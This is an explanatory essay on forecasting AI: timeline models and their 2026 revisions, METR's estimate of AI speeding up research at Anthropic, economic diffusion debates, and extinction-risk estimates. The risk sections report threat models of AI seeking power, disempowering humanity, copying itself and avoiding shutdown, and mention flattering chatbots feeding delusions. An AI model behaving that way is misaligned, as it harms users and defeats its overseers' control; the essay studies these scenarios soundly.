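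The AI Futures Project models this feedback in detail. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods. It estimates how much effective compute it would take to create an automated coder, how much such an AI would speed up research, and how soon the faster research would produce an AI that can also replace the researchers.

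In August the group added a way to estimate when automated coders will arrive from how much AI already speeds up programmers. The method extrapolates the speed-up minus 1, because programmers work at 1 times their normal speed when AI doesn't help at all. If AI now makes programmers 3 times as fast and an automated coder would make them 33 times as fast, the extra speed has to grow from 2 to 32, which is four doublings. If each doubling took six months, automated coders would arrive in two years. The forecaster no longer has to choose a target horizon, but has to choose a target speed-up instead and often has to rely on programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

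### Does the shape of the curve decide the date?

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*. One of those models extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave a large weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On such a curve the horizon becomes infinite in ten times the time the first doubling takes, whatever the starting horizon.

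If the time horizon of the imaginary model from the table first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches one working year in about 23 months. An AI with a horizon of one minute, nearly a thousand times shorter, would get there in 37 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the two would take 31 and 76 months. On the accelerating curve, the date therefore depends surprisingly little on how good AI is today and mostly on the assumed acceleration. Titotal argued that the group had given weak reasons for that assumption, and that its curve fitted METR's past data poorly.

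In a reply, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that if an AI that can do software projects of any length is possible, the time horizon must become infinite at some point, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. He also thought that going from one-month to two-month projects probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects.

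This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when, and the forecast depends on the timing. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues themselves listed disagreement about the bend as one of the method's main weaknesses, because it could lead to vastly different predictions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anyone modelling this feedback needs to know how much AI is speeding up research now. On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate for Anthropic, after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

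The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many tests of ability into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

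Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

A deeper objection is that test scores don't come in equal units. A pupil who goes from 80% to 90% in an exam may have learned much more than one who goes from 40% to 60%. Readers of *AI 2027* would like to know how many times faster AI is improving, but *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can only show which model is better. If so, a finding that AI is improving "twice as fast" partly reflects how the index spaces its scores.

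Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast, because it would have no more computers for running experiments than before.

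Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible readings. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

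Anthropic may have had reasons both to overstate and to understate how much its research was speeding up. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might have welcomed faster research. But faster progress could also bring the company under the stricter rules of its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

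METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as new data came in. Whether there is a bottleneck matters a great deal for the date, because a one-off doubling of the speed of progress halves the remaining wait, while a doubling that leads to further doublings shortens it much more.

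### The move to 2027

Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. All its forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

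They used several methods, with these results for the superhuman researcher:

| What the method extrapolates | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| How much research speed each point on the ability index adds | July or December 2027 |
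| Simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company and covers about a year. The simulations that match METR's estimate are also odd evidence, because they are a small fraction of what the model produced. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

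Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating a serious possibility as the expected outcome.

### What good revisions look like

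The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since it published *AI 2027*.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding in 2027, in the published scenario |
| Early 2026 | Autonomous coding probably in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
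| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The early 2026 entry comes from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* and the April one from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The entries cover different milestones, so they don't show exactly how far the group's dates moved, but the group went from moving them later to moving them earlier.

A sceptic could say that a method which gives 2027, then the early 2030s, then 2027 again isn't measuring anything. The group could answer that progress was slower than the scenario in 2025 and faster in 2026, and that it would have been stubborn to ignore this. The dates alone can't settle the argument, but probability theory gives a better test because it limits how a good forecaster's probabilities can change over time.

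A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. Suppose a report due next week will move her probability of some event to either 70% or 20%, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Her probability today should already be 45%, the average of the two. If she says 20%, she is ignoring the even chance that the report will move her to 70%.

Slow drift towards later dates is normal as long as the event has not happened. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in every remaining year has a median date about six and a half years away. If a year passes and nothing happens, her median is still six and a half years away, so the date has moved a year later although she has made no mistake. The AI Futures Project's date moved too far in 2025 for this to explain, so the group must also have seen signs of slower progress.

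The rule also limits how often big jumps should happen. A forecaster who starts at 10% should reach 50% at some point in at most one case in five. If she reached 50% more often, and half of those events occurred, then more than 10% of all the events would occur and her first forecasts would have been too low. Jumps like Sentinel's can easily fit within this limit. If its forecasters had raised the chance of superhuman AI by 2028 from 25% to 50%, the rule would allow a rise like that in up to half of cases.

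Repeated reversals are more suspicious. If we square each change in a good forecaster's probability and add up the squares until the answer is known, the total should average p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 50%, that average is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, 60%, 20% and finally 100% when the event happens has a total of 1.05. One such total could be bad luck, but a forecaster who averaged that over many questions would clearly be overreacting to news. A forecaster whose average was far below p(1 − p) would be reacting too little.

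By these standards, forecasters in 2026 seem to have updated too slowly rather than overreacted. In April, August and November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Three moves in the same direction happen by chance one time in four, so this alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that Anthropic had already published much of the news. About six weeks before METR's report, it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5, and later 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Zvi thinks that many people who were shocked in November were making updates they should have made months earlier. METR added an independent check and an estimate of AI's share, which justified some further movement, but probably not all of it.

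The AI Futures Project was right to revise its dates, but that doesn't make its earlier method a good one. In August the group wrote that its modelling and evidence had improved and that it felt somewhat more confident. This was less than three months before an observation to which its most aggressive forecast had given a chance of less than 4%. If a rival model had given that observation a 40% chance, it would now deserve at least ten times as much weight relative to the group's model as it did before. The group's new dates deserve wide error bars because its earlier forecast made this observation so unlikely.

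Forecasts would be much easier to judge if forecasters published, with every revision, their probabilities of reaching the same milestone by the same fixed years. The new forecasts for 2027 can at least be checked soon. But they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher by the predicted date will not show whether the forecast was wrong.

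## Can the effects of AI on society be predicted?

Even if we knew exactly when AI would overtake the best human researchers, we would still have to guess what would happen to jobs, incomes and politics afterwards. Two famous forecasts, one by an economist and one by a pioneer of AI, show how such guesses can go wrong.

### Keynes and Hinton

John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in the more advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, at a time when many people in Britain thought economic progress was over. This required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now roughly four to six times its 1930 level, so his prediction is about right four years before the deadline. It held even though he had assumed that there would be no important wars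 and no important increase in population, and both assumptions were wrong.

Keynes also expected people to share the little work that remained, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. Full-time employees in rich countries still work more than twice that. If an hour's work produces five times as much as in 1930, someone could earn the income from a 48-hour week in 1930 by working less than ten hours, but most people have worked longer and consumed more. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* puts much of the blame on inequality, because the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Keynes's own essay suggests another reason. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the desire to be ahead of their neighbours, and admitted that the second kind might be insatiable. He projected growth using compound interest,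 but the length of the working week depended on what people would want once they were rich.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk to a World Bank conference, Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades. He doubts that the growth depends on any particular ability in which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. If AI makes it cheaper to read a scan, doctors may order more scans. Hinton's advice could therefore have been wrong even if his forecast of AI's abilities was right.

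### From test scores to social change

Narayanan divides the path from a new AI method to a changed society into stages. Each stage requires its own kind of evidence, and different factors slow each one.

| Stage | Example | Evidence | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Test scores | Researchers all following the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | Unreliable results |
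| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn, safety worries |
| Adaptation | Organisations changing how they work | Economic statistics | Management, laws and customs |

An AI that passes the bar exam may still be of little use to lawyers, who don't spend their days answering exam questions. Even a useful product may go unused. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

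AI's effect on output also depends on how many hours people use it and how much more they get done in those hours. According to Narayanan's figures, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI. Even if AI had doubled their output in those hours, total output would have risen by no more than 3.5%.

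More output doesn't always benefit society either. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and the case may take longer. The guide describes such arms races in law and scientific research.

The last stage, AI's effects on society, is the hardest to foresee. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but most of its predictions about society did not get even the direction of change right, as Kokotajlo conceded. Few people expected AI companions to become so popular, or flattering chatbots to feed some users' delusions. Many expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but by 2025 this had not happened on the scale they feared.

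### The part that doesn't speed up

Simple arithmetic explains why a large improvement in one part of a job may do little for the whole. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The job then takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its former time, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If 90% of a job becomes instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, because Gene Amdahl used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding more processors to a computer.

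| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times as fast | AI does it 100 times as fast | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Better AI makes almost no difference in the first row, because people already spend nearly all their time on the other half of the job. Moving from the first row to the third makes a much larger difference. A forecaster therefore needs to know which tasks AI will still be unable to do, and can't learn this from test scores for the tasks it already does well.

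Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test and approve. If AI made discovery instantaneous, each drug would still take six years, about 1.7 times faster than before. But the formula gives the time for a single job. A company with a hundred promising drugs could test them all at once if it found enough patients, and after six years it would have a hundred new drugs instead of a few. Testing and approval may also get faster, since computer simulations might replace some trials and regulators might change the rules.

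### The case for explosive growth

Some economists think AI could make the economy grow at around 30% a year, ten times as fast as it does now. Growth is slow today partly because a company that builds a second factory also needs a second workforce. If machines could do all the work, the company could build the workforce too.

Suppose a factory without human workers produces enough each year to build 30% of another factory like it. If the owners reinvest everything, output grows by 30% a year and doubles every 2.6 years, until they run short of land, energy or materials. If machines also do the research, the larger economy can fund more of it, and the resulting better methods raise the growth rate.

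Karger and colleagues summarise several versions of this argument. In 2023 Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which automating both production and research accelerates growth. In 2024 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds that growth would become explosive by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. In one of Korinek's models, output grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

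All these results depend on AI replacing people in nearly all work. If 10% of the work still needs a human, the economy eventually reaches the limit in the table. People who expect explosive growth reply that sufficiently capable AI would take over the last 10% too, and that the enormous profits from doing so would give companies a strong incentive to try.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades. Electricity shows why it could take that long. Factory owners at first swapped the steam engine for one large electric motor, and most of the benefit came only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

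In their view, many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI can't overcome them by improving itself. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Solving such problems requires many organisations to agree, and a more intelligent program may not help much with that.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI changes society. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who name an obstacle, such as clinical trials, without asking whether drug testing can become faster. Their view makes the speed of change partly a matter of choice.

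They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended projects, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. In the same months, AI was proving famous conjectures. The "growing chasm" they see between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them could explain the difference. A computer can check a proof, but nobody has a similar test for whether a research question was worth asking.

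One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that AI, unlike a motor, can help companies adopt it. It can write the software that connects it to a company's systems and help train the staff. New companies can also build everything around AI from the start and take customers from old ones that adapt too slowly. This would speed up adoption most where anyone can start a business, and least in hospitals, courts and air traffic control.

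### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The table shows each group's median forecasts for around 2050, overall and if AI progress is rapid. At the time of the survey, economic growth was about 2.4% a year, and 62% of adults had a job or were looking for one.

| Group | Growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force | Share if AI progress is rapid |
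|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030, defined partly as AI being able to do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days. They gave the rapid scenario 14%. They still expected modest economic growth, mainly because electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

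Even a modest increase in growth would compound, making the economy 25% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the economists' main forecast. They expected AI to reduce the labour force by about 10 million people, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%.

No group forecast growth close to 30%. For the rapid scenario, the median economist gave only a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 7% in 2050. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks in 2030. Advocates of explosive growth could object that this is not all tasks, but AI would have another twenty years to learn the rest.

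The survey also has weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 121. They showed everyone charts of past growth next to the questions, which may have kept the answers close to historical rates. Economists can also agree on a median forecast and still be unsure of it. Karger and colleagues attribute about 80% of the variation in the growth forecasts for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16% to disagreement about AI's effects, and 0.3% to disagreement about its progress.

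### The evidence from 2026

AI's abilities improved greatly in 2026, but businesses changed more slowly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown.

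The McKinsey figure may be weaker evidence for slow diffusion than it looks, because the effects of AI could grow a lot without changing it. A company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of profit to 20% would count the same in both years. Competition can also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, in which case AI would raise output without raising profits.

The employment studies are harder to interpret. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations that AI affects most was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

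The 19% gap is larger than the share of these young people's jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so nearly half the gap comes from growth in the other group.

The three economists say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their results, that they can't yet tell whether AI is the cause. It could be, since the declines occur mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and the gap remains when the economists exclude technology companies. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.

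Studies from other countries agree more about the pattern than about the cause. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no clear fall in the total number of employees. This fits the US data, which show that employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. But Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2025 study of Denmark found a similar fall in young people's employment that was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI.

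### What would separate the two views

Most of these findings fit both views. If explosive growth begins only when AI can do nearly all work, profits should stay flat and growth ordinary until shortly before then. A fall in junior hiring also fits slow diffusion, since ordinary technologies have destroyed some occupations. Another mathematical breakthrough would not settle the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that new breakthroughs should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, because it concerns how fast society changes.

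US growth of more than 7% a year for several years, outside a recovery from a recession, would be strong evidence against slow diffusion. Growth of 3% would be weak evidence either way, because it could also be an early stage of something faster. An earlier sign of fast diffusion would be companies with almost no staff taking large markets from established ones, since that would mean the spread of AI no longer depends on old organisations adapting.

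The prediction of explosive growth is harder to refute because it applies only if AI can replace almost all human labour. Its defenders can explain any year of ordinary growth by saying that such AI doesn't exist yet. The best evidence against it would be an occupation in which AI had been able to do every task, cheaply and reliably, for five or ten years while output hardly changed. If this happened in many occupations, something other than the technology would clearly be holding back growth.

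Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic therefore counts somewhat against their thesis. But AI could speed up research without speeding up courts or hospitals, so people could agree on everything METR measured and still disagree about how AI will affect those institutions. Some people who disagree have bet on economic growth instead.

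### Forecasts that change the outcome

Economic forecasts also affect the people they describe. If medical students had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, hospitals would now be short of radiologists. Forecasts may already be affecting junior office workers, since an employer who expects AI to do their work next year may stop hiring them now. In payroll data, this would be hard to tell apart from AI already doing the work.

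A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose a ministry expects 10% of junior office jobs to disappear if it publishes nothing, but knows that a published forecast will frighten employers into cutting more. If it forecasts a loss of *p*%, the actual loss will be (10 + *p*/2)%. A forecast of 10% would therefore lead to a loss of 15%. A forecast of 20% would be accurate, but twice as many jobs would disappear as if the ministry had published nothing.

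Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that if people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always a number that stays correct after it is published. Governments often don't react smoothly. One might, for example, ignore any published risk of 10% or less and act on anything higher. If the risk of some disaster is 20% without action and 1% with it, any published figure up to 10% is too low, and any higher figure is too high. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both risks, but events can only test one of them.

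Forecasts about AI are often meant to influence what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, because they want institutions to keep control of the technology. If governments take their advice and AI spreads slowly as a result, that will not show that it would have spread slowly without the advice.

Published forecasts can also affect other forecasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that if another contest rewards people for guessing each other's answers, they can use the medians published after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Later forecasts may then agree with earlier ones without any new evidence.

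### Minds that nobody can simulate

In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable in a more basic way. He thought such intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. He had run into this problem as a young writer, when he proposed a story about a human with superhuman intelligence and his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

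People usually predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the other person's place. An economist can guess how a company will respond to a new tax because she can think of the same options as its managers. This method fails when the important decisions are made by minds that see options she can't. To work out everything such a mind would do, she would have to be as intelligent as it is.

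Some forecasts are still possible under this argument. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that she will lose, because she knows the rules and her opponent's goal. Forecasters would know some of the rules for a superhuman AI, because the laws of physics would still limit it. They would know much less about its goals, so they couldn't say which of the many physically possible futures it would bring about.

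Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, but they also do not try to predict beyond a certain point. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They differ from Vinge mainly about how soon that point will come.

If superhuman AI is close, forecasts for the middle of the century become less reliable. Suppose a forecaster can use ordinary trends to predict the economy of 2050 fairly well if no such AI exists by then, but hardly at all if it does. If she thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, there is an 80% chance, in her view, that those trends will be a useful guide. If the news of 2026 raises her estimate to 80%, the chance that the trends will be useful falls to 20%. She may therefore be less able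 to predict the economy of 2050 even though she has learned a great deal about AI.

The economists' answers show a milder form of this. Their forecasts of growth in 2030 had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points if AI progress was slow or moderate and 2.0 if it was rapid. In the rapid scenario, the middle 80% of their combined forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ran from about 45% to 65%, a range that extends from below any level in modern US history to above today's level.

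## Where do probabilities of human extinction from AI come from, and can they be tested?

Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. A probability of extinction from AI is therefore a judgement. Forecasters either estimate it directly or estimate the probability of each step leading to extinction and multiply the results. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such judgements in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the best-executed exercise of its kind, even though they think the numbers are no use for policy.

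### The tournament's estimates

The table gives the participants' probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as reported in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but the disagreement within each group is larger. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

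Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions whose answers would come too late to prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, someone who sincerely believes that only far more capable AI will be dangerous would show the same pattern. That belief less easily explains why the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was.

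How the question is asked can matter even more than who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public for a percentage, and their median for extinction from AI was 2%. It then told people from the same sample that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000 and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard. Asking for a percentage may anchor people too, because everyday percentages are rarely below 1%. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

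### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

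Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant.

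| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

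The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

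The two groups disagreed mostly about speed. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap, because the sceptics still gave a 1% chance, and the concerned group 32%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

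Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. For example, large mammals died out on most continents after humans came. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps.

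Participants and organisers then looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. They considered about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

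The evidence could still change both people's estimates. The researchers show how informative the better questions were by giving an equivalent example for each group. A concerned person at 25% might drop to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and rise to 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic at 1% might rise to 3.4% or fall to 0.4%. These are large changes for both, but the sceptic's highest estimate is still below the concerned person's lowest.

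The two groups also differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would emerge or an AI would be caught seeking power. Progress in many AI abilities, though constantly debated, was not a strong crux for either group. One of the more informative questions for both was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that a single question is unlikely to settle a disagreement this large, because if one could, people would already disagree less.

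### Multiplying the steps

Breaking an estimate into steps at least shows where people disagree. Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, and he assigns each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
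|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
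| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He called his estimate highly unstable and said his main aim was to help people argue productively.

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Six steps at 80% each give 26% when multiplied together, and six at 60% give 5%. Two people could both describe their estimate for each step as "probably" and reach totals that differ by more than a factor of five. A forecaster who gave every step the same probability could double the total from 5% to 10% by raising that probability from just 61% to 68%.

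One criticism is that a chain like this covers only one route to disaster, as Carlsmith acknowledges. His estimate leaves out, for example, people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe and anything that happens after 2070. Three other routes, each with an independent 2% chance, would raise his original 5% to about 11%. Even if all six of his numbers are accepted, their product is therefore a lower limit on the total risk from AI.

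How likely disaster seems also depends on which probabilities forecasters multiply. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the concerned group described their own position by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction. If survival depended on six safeguards all working, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have a 26% chance of surviving. The arithmetic is the same as before, but a long list of conditions for survival makes disaster look likely.

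A second criticism is that people who multiply the probabilities of several steps tend to forget that the steps are connected. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 split the contest for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and so put his chance of winning at 2%. Trump won, and Silver later admitted that his estimate had been far too low.

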